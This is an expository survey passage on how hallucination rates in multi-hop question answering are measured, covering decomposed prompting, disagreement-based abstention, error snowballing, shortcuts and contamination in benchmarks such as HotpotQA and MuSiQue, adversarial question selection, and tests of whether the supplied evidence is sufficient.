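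- *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

The last result is a reason not to apply the worst figures to ordinary questions. Facts a model learned from a few artificial sentences seem harder to combine than facts that appeared in many contexts during training.

Giving models the documents doesn't remove the gap either. Meng and colleagues found that models failed on up to 18% of two-hop questions despite answering both sub-questions correctly. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), 87.3% of wrong answers came after the search had found the evidence for the final answer.

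### The same plan run in three ways

If models go wrong when combining facts, giving them the right sub-questions should help. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using 1,433 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle, FRAMES, CRAG and Mintaka. Nine models answered closed-book, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in late 2025.

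Each question had a plan made of sub-questions. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the plan asks for the founding members, then for their capitals, and then for the northernmost of these. The researchers checked every plan by hand, so that a bad plan could not be the cause of a wrong answer. They then put each question to each model in three ways:

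- **Direct:** the model saw only the question.
- **Whole plan at once:** the model saw all the sub-questions and answered them in a single response.
- **One hop per call:** the model received each sub-question separately, with earlier answers filled in, and could not see the original question or the other steps. A last call put the answers together.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, and GPT-5.1 with the direct prompt, and the change in percentage points with each of the other prompts.

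| Question set | Qwen3-32B, direct | Whole plan | One hop per call | GPT-5.1, direct | Whole plan | One hop per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 18.7% | +26.0 | +25.2 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Mintaka | 38.6% | +20.5 | +14.8 | 86.2% | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| HotpotQA | 31.4% | −0.7 | −3.7 | 73.7% | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| CRAG | 27.0% | +10.4 | +8.6 | 65.0% | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| FRAMES | 14.3% | +8.9 | +7.2 | 72.4% | −0.3 | −6.5 |
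| MuSiQue | 16.0% | +6.2 | +3.9 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |

On Bamboogle, the plan more than doubled Qwen's accuracy, so the model must have had many facts that it did not combine on its own. On MuSiQue, Qwen still got 78% of the questions wrong even with a correct plan. Most of those failures probably come from missing or false facts, which a plan can't fix.

For GPT-5.1, the plan made little difference. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalized the necessary reasoning. GPT-5.1's reasoning setting may be a simpler explanation. It ran at medium effort, so it could work through the hops before answering even under the direct prompt, which told models to give only a short answer and show no reasoning. Some of Qwen's improvement may be due to the few worked examples in the whole-plan prompt, which the direct prompt lacked.

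Asking for one hop per call made GPT-5.1 less accurate on five of the six sets. A sub-question on its own may lack the context that settles an ambiguous name, and an error at the first hop enters the next call as if it were true. Some of the correct direct answers may also have come from shortcuts that don't work when the model has to answer each hop.

### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

The plan is equivalent to the question, so a model with stable knowledge should give the same final answer to both. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct answer matched the answer it reached by working through one hop per call only 59.7% of the time. On Mintaka, an easier dataset, the two matched 92.3% of the time.

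Madhwal and colleagues turned this into an abstention method. The system puts the question to the model directly and again with the plan, and replies "I don't know" if the two final answers differ. They scored the method by its precision, meaning the share of rejected answers that were in fact wrong, and its recall, meaning the share of wrong answers that it rejected. These are the results for GPT-5.1 with the whole plan at once:

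| Question set | Direct answers that were wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 86% | 63% |
| FRAMES | 28% | 66% | 52% |
| Mintaka | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 75% | 59% |

Rejecting answers at random would give a precision equal to the figure in the second column, so disagreement is a useful warning sign on all four sets. On MuSiQue, the method would cut the share of all questions that GPT-5.1 answers wrongly from 46% to about 19%, and the error rate among the answers it still gives from 46% to about 30%. But coverage would fall to about 65%, and about nine in every 100 questions would lose a correct answer.

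Precision is even higher for weaker models, but this is less informative because more of their answers are wrong to begin with. For Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, with one hop per call, precision was 91%. The model's direct answers were wrong 84% of the time, so rejecting answers at random would have given only slightly lower precision. The recall of 86% is more impressive, although a method that rejects nearly every answer would also have high recall.

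When the direct and whole-plan answers disagree, the system abstains instead of switching to the whole-plan answer, because that answer is usually no better. For GPT-5.1, both answers were wrong in about 67% of disagreements. The plan corrected a wrong answer in 15% of disagreements and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18%.

The method can't catch an error that the model repeats under both prompts. This happened often enough on CRAG that asking GPT-5.1 "Are you sure?" detected errors better than the method did, though asking did worse on the other five sets. Combining the two checks worked better on CRAG than either alone.

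A common alternative is to ask the same question several times and abstain unless most of the answers agree. With seven attempts and a simple majority rule, this caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue. That result overstates the advantage of the disagreement method, because a model that repeats itself easily reaches a majority. With its best threshold, repeated sampling did slightly better than the disagreement method for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worse for the three open models in that comparison.

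Disagreement-based abstention also uses between five and six times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it needs a good plan. Qwen2.5-72B wrote valid plans for 103 of 120 questions in a manual check, so a strong model could often write its own. Because the method compares only final answers, a disagreement doesn't show which hop failed.

### When an early mistake causes later ones

Some errors simply follow from earlier ones, as when a model is asked where the author of *The Trial* was born, takes the author to be Thomas Mann, and answers "Lübeck". Researchers call it snowballing when a model defends an early mistake with further false claims, including some it would reject if asked about them separately. It might say that Mann wrote the novel while working for an insurance company in Prague.

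Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and justified this with a false factorization, 13 × 745.

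The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of them. These percentages may be somewhat inflated, because the correct answer was generally "no" and a model that leaned towards "no" would have done well.

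Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, compared with 87% of its wrong answers without the prompt. Snowballing therefore became much rarer overall, but a report could show it falling or rising depending on whether the denominator is all answers or only wrong ones.

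The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models do not reliably correct mistakes in their reasoning, even though they often go back over their work with phrases like "but wait". This evidence comes mostly from 2025 and from mathematics. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that these rechecks mostly confirmed the first answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed solutions into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy remained far below what the models reached when starting afresh.

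A factual mistake may be even harder to recover from. Redoing a calculation can expose an error by giving a different result, but rereading "Mann wrote *The Trial*" provides no new evidence about who wrote it.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied factual errors directly, using questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. Models explicitly rechecked their reasoning about twice as often when it ended in a hallucination as when it ended correctly. The researchers argue that this reflection reinforces false claims. But hard questions could cause both the rechecking and the errors, so the comparison alone doesn't show that reflection is responsible.

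The researchers also edited the reasoning where the false claim first arose, but this corrected the outcome in only 22.5% of cases. However, they had kept only questions on which the model hallucinated consistently over repeated attempts, and such errors are probably the hardest to correct.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one unsupported claim in a longer text raises the chance that the next will also be unsupported. The ratio of that chance to the chance after a supported claim rose from 1.08 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. From this the paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in either case. After a supported claim, the chance fell from 74% for the smaller model to 29% for the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and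 50% after an unsupported claim. These texts were not multi-hop answers, where the second fact depends on the first by design, so the ratios for chains could be much higher.

### Checking the written steps

A grader can find the hop where a chain fails by splitting the model's written reasoning into steps and comparing them with a reference chain. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) did this for several models and found many partly correct chains, even where the number of hops matched the reference. It also found extra hops in up to 70% of one small model's answers to questions that required inference. An extra hop is not necessarily a mistake, because a model may take a different valid route or check a fact twice.

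When there is no reference chain, a judge model can look for flaws in the steps themselves. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives the judge instructions, written for mathematics, to mark the earliest flawed step even if the final answer is right, and warns that later steps may depend on that error. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) also classifies only the first fatal error in a failed chain. Marking only the first error suits factual chains too, because marking both "Mann" and "Lübeck" as false would count one gap in knowledge twice.

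Counts of first errors can still mislead unless researchers divide each count by the number of chains that were correct before that hop. Suppose that 20 of 100 two-hop chains first go wrong at hop one and 16 at hop two. Only 80 chains reached hop two with the right bridge entity, so the error rate is 20% at each hop and the two are equally difficult, even though the raw counts make hop one look harder.

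How often correct answers rest on wrong steps depends a good deal on how "rest on" is defined. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analyzed 24 cases in which a model reached the correct answer to a scientific problem but made an error in its reasoning. The error left the answer without a valid argument in only two cases. In some of the others, the model corrected the error before finishing. A grader who marks every false sentence will therefore report far more bad reasoning than one who marks only the errors the conclusion depends on.

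Results from Madhwal and colleagues imply that about 24% of GPT-5.1's correct direct answers to multi-hop questions in MuSiQue changed when the model had to answer one hop per call. This probably overstates how often GPT-5.1 reached the right answer by a wrong route, because a model can also fail a sub-question for lack of context. In the English test by Meng and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B failed the first sub-question for just 7% of its correct answers, but that test supplied the documents and counted only first-hop failures.

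### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A chain with no false steps could still be misleading if the model reached its answer in some other way. The clearest case is an explanation that comes after the answer. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, when GPT-4 wrote "No" before giving a factorization, the factorization could not have been the basis for that answer.

A model may also not need the intermediate steps to reach its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the bridge entity inside a small Llama model as it answered two-hop questions without writing any steps. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the year was correct. The model seems to have gone straight from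 the film to the year.

The main technique translates a model's internal state into the words it most resembles, and it can miss information stored in another form. A second technique and an experiment that directly changed the model's internal state gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the first technique simply missed something. If asked to show its work, the model might well write down the right director, but that would not establish that it had used the director to find the year.

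Researchers can test whether a model relies on a written step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes to match. If a researcher replaces "Franz Kafka" with "Thomas Mann" in the model's reasoning and lets it continue, a model that relies on the step should answer "Lübeck". If it still answers "Prague", it may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. The low success rate of the edits by Lu and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. The models may have stayed consistent with their earlier claims despite the edits, or the corrected claims may never have determined the answer.

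## How does the choice of questions change the rate?

A hallucination rate is an average over a set of questions, so it depends on which questions the researchers choose, even if the formula stays the same. A model that jumps from a film to its director's birth year without identifying the director will do well on questions where that jump works and badly on the rest. It will also do better on facts that appear often in its training text, and worse on questions chosen because models got them wrong.

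### Two-hop questions that need one hop

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs. The question's writer used two of them, and the other eight are distractors on similar subjects. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model needs both useful paragraphs. They built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two, and answered from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain the answer. It scored 67 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 70.

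One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. As with the question about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel, a model can skip the first hop, because only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo. Even when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model scored 52.

People can use these shortcuts too. On a sample of questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87 when they had all ten paragraphs, and others scored 82 without one of the two useful paragraphs. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed two hops. Of the rest, 35 had distractors that were too weak, 26 gave more clues than a reader needed, 8 were single-fact questions, and 4 had a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

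Shortcuts lower the measured rate of wrong answers. The lower rate is accurate for those particular questions, since a right answer is just as useful to the user when the model reaches it by a shortcut, but it may not hold elsewhere. When the one-paragraph model had to work with 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia plus the two useful ones, its score fell from 67 to 53 because many more paragraphs looked like plausible sources.

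Shortcuts can also hide the effect of chain length. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a model able to guess the last hop without the earlier ones has the same chance of success however long the chain is. If its guesses are right 70% of the time, it would outperform a model that works through every hop of a four-hop chain with 90% accuracy per hop, which would succeed about 66% of the time.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

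Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-fact questions in five existing collections. They joined two questions when the answer to the first appeared by name in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) joins with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Before crowd workers rewrote such chains as natural questions, the researchers took several precautions:

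- They deleted the bridge entity from the second question, leaving in effect "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models with ten paragraphs. If the models could still find the answer, they dropped the question. Only 26.5% of second questions survived.
- They dropped first questions that models could answer with no paragraphs at all. About 75% survived.
- They took the distractors from paragraphs that belonged to other questions in the pool, so a model could not pick out the useful ones by their general character.
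- They made sure that no sub-question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training part of the set appeared again in the test part.

A model limited to one paragraph scored 65 on HotpotQA and 60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 32 on MuSiQue. Leaving out the test with the deleted bridge entity raised the MuSiQue score to 59. Dividing the questions between training and testing at random raised it to 85, so most of the apparent skill on a carelessly divided set can come from repetition between training and test questions.

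Some shortcuts probably remain in MuSiQue. A system that worked through the questions one hop at a time scored 58 on two-hop questions, 48 on three-hop questions and 28 on four-hop questions, roughly the decline expected if errors accumulate. A system that answered in one go scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, so it probably wasn't carrying out every hop.

The larger version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, which has the same wording but comes with paragraphs that lack the answer to one sub-question. A model has to judge whether each version is answerable, and it scores nothing for the pair if it misjudges either. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 36 to 2, while the best multi-hop system's score fell from 52 to 35.

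The twins are especially useful for studying hallucination because the documents support no answer to them, so the right response is to abstain. But they suited the models of 2021 better than current ones. A current model may have learned in training who succeeded Nujoma, and if it gives the name when the paragraph is missing, the scoring counts a true answer as a failure. Researchers who use the twins today need to tell the model to rely only on the documents, and even then they are measuring how well it follows that instruction as much as how often it invents answers.

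### Shortcuts in the training text

A model that answers closed-book can use shortcuts from its training data. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the creators of HotpotQA) give the example of a prompt to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to identify the year, 1984, and then the host. But Johansson and the United States appear together in so many texts that a model could produce the country without identifying the year.

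The researchers began with about 100,000 two-hop prompts and kept the 7,232 whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document in a search of 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. To detect lucky guesses, they also removed the name from the prompt ("In the year the person was born..."). If the model still gave the right country, they left that prompt out of its score.

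Without writing out any steps, GPT-4o completed 7.6% of the chains for which it knew both facts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 8.4%. On a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of these precautions, scores were about three times as high on average. The celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap have the same weakness. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appear together in a single public training collection, so the true gap was probably wider than published.

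The 7.6% should be read with caution because the filter changed the subject matter as well as removing shortcuts. About 96% of the surviving prompts have a year as the bridge entity, and most of those ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. GPT-4o completed 5.7% of chains through a year and 84.5% of those through a country, so a set split evenly between the two would have given about 45%. The threefold difference is more trustworthy than the 7.6% because both sides of that comparison had a similar mix of subjects.

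The choice of questions matters most when a test forbids written reasoning. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it completed 92.8% of the same kind of multi-hop chains without needing a shortcut.

### Familiar facts and familiar questions

A model's training data may include a test question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination, and some also use the word when the data includes only the facts behind the question. Either can lower the measured rate. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of a test and gets 30% of the remaining questions wrong, its measured rate is 24%, but its expected rate on new questions of the same kind is 30%.

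MuSiQue shows how a question set can become familiar to models. In 2021, a model that saw only the questions scored less than 5. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 without documents, and in closed-book tests by Madhwal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 54% of its sample correctly. Much of this rise must come from real knowledge, since newer models have learned more about the world. But MuSiQue has been public since 2021, and its source collections are older, so nobody outside the models' developers can say how much comes from memorizing the test.

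The end date of a model's training data visibly affects its accuracy. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models on questions written in March 2024 about films and sport. The table shows each model's accuracy without documents and the date its training data ends.

| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
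|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5% | 16% | 22% |
| Sport, all | 16% | 24% | 33% |
| Sport, fast-changing facts | 4% | 12% | 27% |

The newest model is less than half the size of the other two, so size doesn't explain the rise. The researchers also argue that general ability doesn't explain it, because the newest model's rating on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of chatbots, was only 6.7% higher than the oldest one's. This argument is weak because percentages of such ratings mean little, and the 84-point difference implies that the newer model would win about 62% of votes against the older one. The especially steep rise on fast-changing facts is better evidence that exposure matters. But these figures measure accuracy, which could rise just as much with no fall in false answers if a model declined to answer whatever it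 didn't know.

One remedy is to write questions about facts newer than the model. The same researchers built HybridRAG-Bench to do this. Their program collects research papers published after the models' training data ends, and a language model extracts facts from them and links these into a network. The program then picks chains of linked facts and has a language model turn them into questions. This produced 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, policy and bioinformatics. Because the process is automatic, anyone can repeat it for newer models. Human annotators checked 300 of the questions and judged 92% of the answer keys correct.

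Without documents, Qwen2.5-72B answered between 23% and 28% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. A model should get almost everything wrong under that condition if every fact is new. The results on the AI papers suggest that part of the reason is the type of question. The model got 68% of the counterfactual questions right, compared with 16% of the ordinary multi-hop questions. Counterfactual questions ask how an outcome would change under a different condition, and general background knowledge may often be enough to answer them. New papers also repeat old facts, so using recent papers makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a model already knows the answers.

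Gu and colleagues went further by inventing the names. They took a network of real facts and renamed everything in it consistently, so Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. This gave them 1,200 pairs of two- to four-hop questions that differ only in their names. Without documents, the six models they tested scored about 20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones, so nearly all of the score on the real names came from memory.

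A score near zero doesn't show how often a model hallucinates, because it doesn't separate abstentions from invented answers. When questions use invented names, researchers have to count the two separately, as HalluLens does for its made-up animals.

When Gu and colleagues supplied ten documents, including all those needed, models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The researchers suggest that memories of the real world can distract a model from the supplied text. *ImplicitHop* found the opposite with longer chains. On six-hop questions with reasoning switched off, models got 4% to 29% right when the facts in the prompt used invented names, and 36% to 71% when they used real ones. The two results are compatible, because in *ImplicitHop* the models combined nearly all chains of up to three hops even with invented names. Familiar names seem to help when the chain is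 too long for the model to follow from the prompt alone.

Familiarity with a subject can also help a model answer questions it has never seen. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained models on invented people, some of whom appeared in text that combined facts about them. The models could then answer new multi-hop questions about those people, but never about people whose facts had only appeared separately. If this holds for ordinary training text, a test about celebrities will give a lower hallucination rate than a test about local officials, even if none of the test questions appeared in the training data.

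A tester can check for leaked questions by keeping some of them private. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so publication doesn't seem to have helped models in general. An average over 86 models could still hide one that had trained on the public questions, and a private question can be about a fact that every model has read many times.

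### Questions that models got wrong

Some question sets contain mostly questions that a model got wrong. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They put the questions to the largest GPT-3 model several times and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. The best model gave a true answer, or a harmless one such as "No comment", to 58% of the full set, and a human participant did so for 94%.

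OpenAI also collected the single-fact questions in its widely used SimpleQA (2024) adversarially against GPT-4's responses, and *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) used answers from ChatGPT 3.5, Puyu and GLM-130B to select its questions.

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) is an unusually strict example in Arabic. Alansari and Luqman tested 17 models on 1,153 questions that had passed a manual quality check, and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then added 500 questions that no model had seen, based on the patterns that had caused the most trouble, including confusing wording, obscure facts and false premises. They scored the same 17 models on all 827 questions. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, 25%, and Noon, a small Arabic model, had the highest, 85%.

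### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, on each of which a model has a 10% chance of error, and 500 hard ones, on each of which it has a 50% chance. Its true error rate on the test is 30%. Researchers ask every question once and keep the ones the model gets wrong, which will be about 50 easy questions and 250 hard ones. They then ask those 300 again. On average, the model will miss 5 of the easy ones and 125 of the hard ones, for an error rate of 43%.

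On the kept questions, the rate falls from 100% to 43% although the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, which happens here because some of the first errors were bad luck that doesn't repeat. A developer who collects a model's failures, rewrites the prompt and retries the same questions will see this kind of improvement even if the new prompt is useless.

The second rate is still well above the true 30%, because five in six of the kept questions are hard, compared with half of the original ones. If *q* is the chance of error on a question, the expected rate on the second try is

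average of *q*² / average of *q* = average of *q* + variance of *q* / average of *q*

In the example, the second rate is 0.30 + 0.04/0.30, or 43%. If every question were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the second rate would return to 30%. If the model gave the same answer every time, each *q* would be 0 or 1, and the second rate would be 100%. Alansari and Luqman set their models to give repeatable answers wherever possible, so a second run on their 327 questions would probably have produced much the same errors.

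The rule for keeping questions also matters. These are the expected results for the same 1,000 questions:

| Questions kept | Number | Error rate on the next try |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 30% |
| Missed on a single try | 300 | 43% |
| Missed at least once in three tries | 573 | 41% |
| Missed on all three tries | 63 | 50% |

TruthfulQA's rule resembles the third row, since its creators dropped a question only if GPT-3 kept getting it right.

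### Why the selecting model is at a disadvantage

Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 30%, but its weak spots are unrelated to the first model's. On the 300 kept questions, it should miss 30%, while the first model misses 43%. The two models are equally reliable, but the one the researchers used for selection looks clearly worse. A closely related model with the same weak spots would look as bad. In general, the selected set raises a model's expected rate by the covariance between its chances of error and the selecting model's, divided by the selecting model's average rate. A ranking on such a set therefore partly measures how similar each model's weak spots are to the selecting model's.

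There is some evidence of this effect. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the TruthfulQA questions that nobody had tested on GPT-3. However, those questions may be easier, and the version of GPT-3 used to filter the others is no longer available for a direct check.

An experiment by Min and colleagues is better controlled because it kept the questions the same. They replaced HotpotQA's distractors with paragraphs that their one-paragraph model mistook for good sources, and its score fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained the model on such distractors, its score recovered to 60. Most of the loss was therefore specific to the version of the model used to choose the distractors.

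The effect could also have distorted TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones. The questions were selected using the largest GPT-3, so it should have looked worse than the smaller versions even if size had no effect on truthfulness. Lin and colleagues considered this and found the same pattern in models not used in the selection, including a family in which the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but weren't based on a misconception. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole finding, although large models from different developers may share weaknesses.

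MuSiQue also used models to discard questions, but it discarded those that a model could answer with necessary information missing. Failing an incomplete question doesn't show that the model would fail the full one, so this rule is much less unfair. As a check, MuSiQue tested an older type of neural network that was not used in the filtering. It scored 14, while a model of the same type as the filters scored 42, so there is no sign that the filtering put the filters' type at a disadvantage.

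When 17 models select the questions, the bias is harder to predict. HalluScore's rule removed questions that only one or two models got wrong, so a model with unusual weak spots may have benefited. GPT-5's hallucinations overlapped least with those of other models, so some of the questions it got wrong were probably among those removed.

### The case for hard questions

Selected sets show differences between strong models that are too small to detect on an ordinary set. Suppose two models get 2% and 4% of ordinary questions wrong, and both always get the same 90% right. On 100 ordinary questions, the expected error counts are two and four, so the worse model could easily make fewer errors by chance. On 100 questions from the other 10%, the expected counts are 20 and 40. Selected sets therefore need fewer questions, which saves a lot of work when people grade the responses, as they did for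 the roughly 14,000 in HalluScore.

Sets also need renewal as models improve. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience leaves out the questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models themselves had not got worse. The effect depends on the formula. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If the tester deletes 30 questions that it got right, the figures change as follows:

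| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong-answer share | 20% | 29% |
| Error rate among answers | 25% | 40% |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | 50% | 50% |

The last of these, which Artificial Analysis publishes as its hallucination rate, doesn't change, because it excludes correct answers. It would change only if the model had missed or declined some of the deleted questions. A model's net score could therefore fall sharply between the old and new versions of the test while its hallucination rate stays the same.

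The main limit of a selected set is that its rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Lin and colleagues say that TruthfulQA tests for a weakness rather than performance on a useful task. On the finished HalluScore set, the 17 models had an average hallucination rate of 58%. The original pool had 1,153 questions, and at most two models had hallucinated on each of the 826 that were discarded. Even if every model had hallucinated on all of the other 327, the average rate on the pool would have been at most 37%, and it was presumably a good deal lower. The pool's writers had also tried to make its questions difficult, so people who ask these models everyday questions in Arabic may see a lower rate still.

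Alansari and Luqman draw the opposite lesson, that general tests may overestimate reliability. Allam, another Arabic model, had done about as well as GPT-4o on an earlier, more general test, but on HalluScore it hallucinated on 69% of questions, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Their conclusion is fair if users often ask confusing or obscure questions, but if users seldom do, the general test better describes what they would experience.

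Keeping only the questions a model misses also skews a multi-hop set toward longer chains, because each hop is another chance to fail. At 90% accuracy per hop, a model misses 19% of two-hop questions and 34% of four-hop ones. If researchers start with equal numbers of each and keep those it misses, about 64% of the result will be four-hop questions. Questions with a faulty answer key will also be overrepresented, since correct answers to them are marked wrong. Reporting a separate rate for each number of hops, along with the original proportions, would let readers correct for the excess of longer questions but not for the faulty answer keys.

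## What changes when the system can look facts up?

When a system answers from documents, its answer can be true but unsupported by them, or false because it faithfully repeats a document that is wrong. Open-book tests therefore measure both whether the answer is true and whether the documents support it. The Kafka question can produce all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

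| Documents in the prompt | Answer | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka wrote the novel; Kafka was born in Prague | Prague | Yes | Yes |
| Kafka wrote the novel; nothing on his birthplace | Prague | Yes | No |
| Kafka wrote the novel; Kafka was born in Brno (a mistake) | Brno | No | Yes |
| Kafka wrote the novel; nothing on his birthplace | Vienna | No | No |

In the second row, the model must have remembered or guessed the birthplace. A grader with an answer key gives the answer full marks, while a grader who checks whether the answer is supported fails it. For "Brno", the grader with the answer key fails the answer and the one who checks support gives it full marks.

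Someone who just wants to know where Kafka was born wants a true answer. A law firm that runs a system over its own files will usually also want the answer to be supported by those files, so that its staff can check it. If the system answers from memory, the staff have nothing to check the answer against, and even if it is true, the next one may be false.

For a multi-hop question, the evidence has to cover every hop. A document that gives Kafka's birthplace doesn't by itself support "Prague", because it doesn't connect Kafka with the novel. A strict grader would fail the answer, while a lenient one might let the model supply that well-known link from memory.

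### Removing the evidence

A correct answer on an ordinary open-book test doesn't show that the model used the documents. To find out, researchers can ask the same question several times and change only the evidence:

| Evidence | For the Kafka question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Documents about other novels | Abstain |
| Part | Kafka wrote the novel | Abstain |
| All | Kafka wrote the novel and was born in Prague | Answer |
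| All, plus extra text | The same, with a page on his job in insurance | Answer |

The first condition shows how often the model answers from memory or guesses. The second, which MuSiQue's unanswerable twins also test, matters most for multi-hop questions, since the model has to notice the missing hop. The last two guard against a model that looks safe only because it declines everything. (The extra text here is harmless. Deliberately misleading documents belong with adversarial prompts.)

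Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, built such chains from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They used 800 questions from each set to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in four ways. They trained one version only on examples with enough evidence. Two others used existing methods for teaching abstention, one working on individual words and the other on whole questions. The fourth used the researchers' own method, boundary training, which also penalized the model if it didn't switch from abstaining to answering exactly when the evidence became complete.

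To locate the switch, they compared the probability of the correct answer's opening with the probability of an abstention:

*s* = log *p*(answer) − log *p*(abstain)

When *s* is positive, the model is more likely to answer than to abstain. They then reported four measures:

- **Pre-boundary abstention:** the share of cases with no evidence or partial evidence in which the model abstained.
- **Boundary activation:** the share of cases with just enough evidence in which *s* was positive.
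- **Post-boundary stability:** the share of cases with extra text in which *s* stayed positive and didn't drop much.
- **Flip accuracy:** the share of questions for which *s* first became positive when the evidence was just enough.

| Training method | Pre-boundary abstention | Boundary activation | Post-boundary stability | Flip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 93% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
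| Word-level abstention | 93% | 93% | 90% | 78% |
| Question-level refusal | 90% | 57% | 46% | 41% |
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0% |

Question-level refusal produced a model that often still declined to answer after it had all the evidence, and it switched from declining to answering at the right point for only 41% of questions. A test that used only unanswerable questions would have missed this, because the first three methods look nearly equal on abstention alone.

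The abstention column also pools two conditions, no evidence and partial evidence. A model that always declined with no evidence and declined 86% of the time with partial evidence would score 93%. Word-level abstention seems to have behaved roughly this way. Its activation exceeds its flip accuracy by 15 percentage points, so it answered about 15% of questions too early. It gave just enough early answers for one per question in that group, as we would expect if nearly all of them came with partial evidence. Separate figures for the two conditions would show whether they did.

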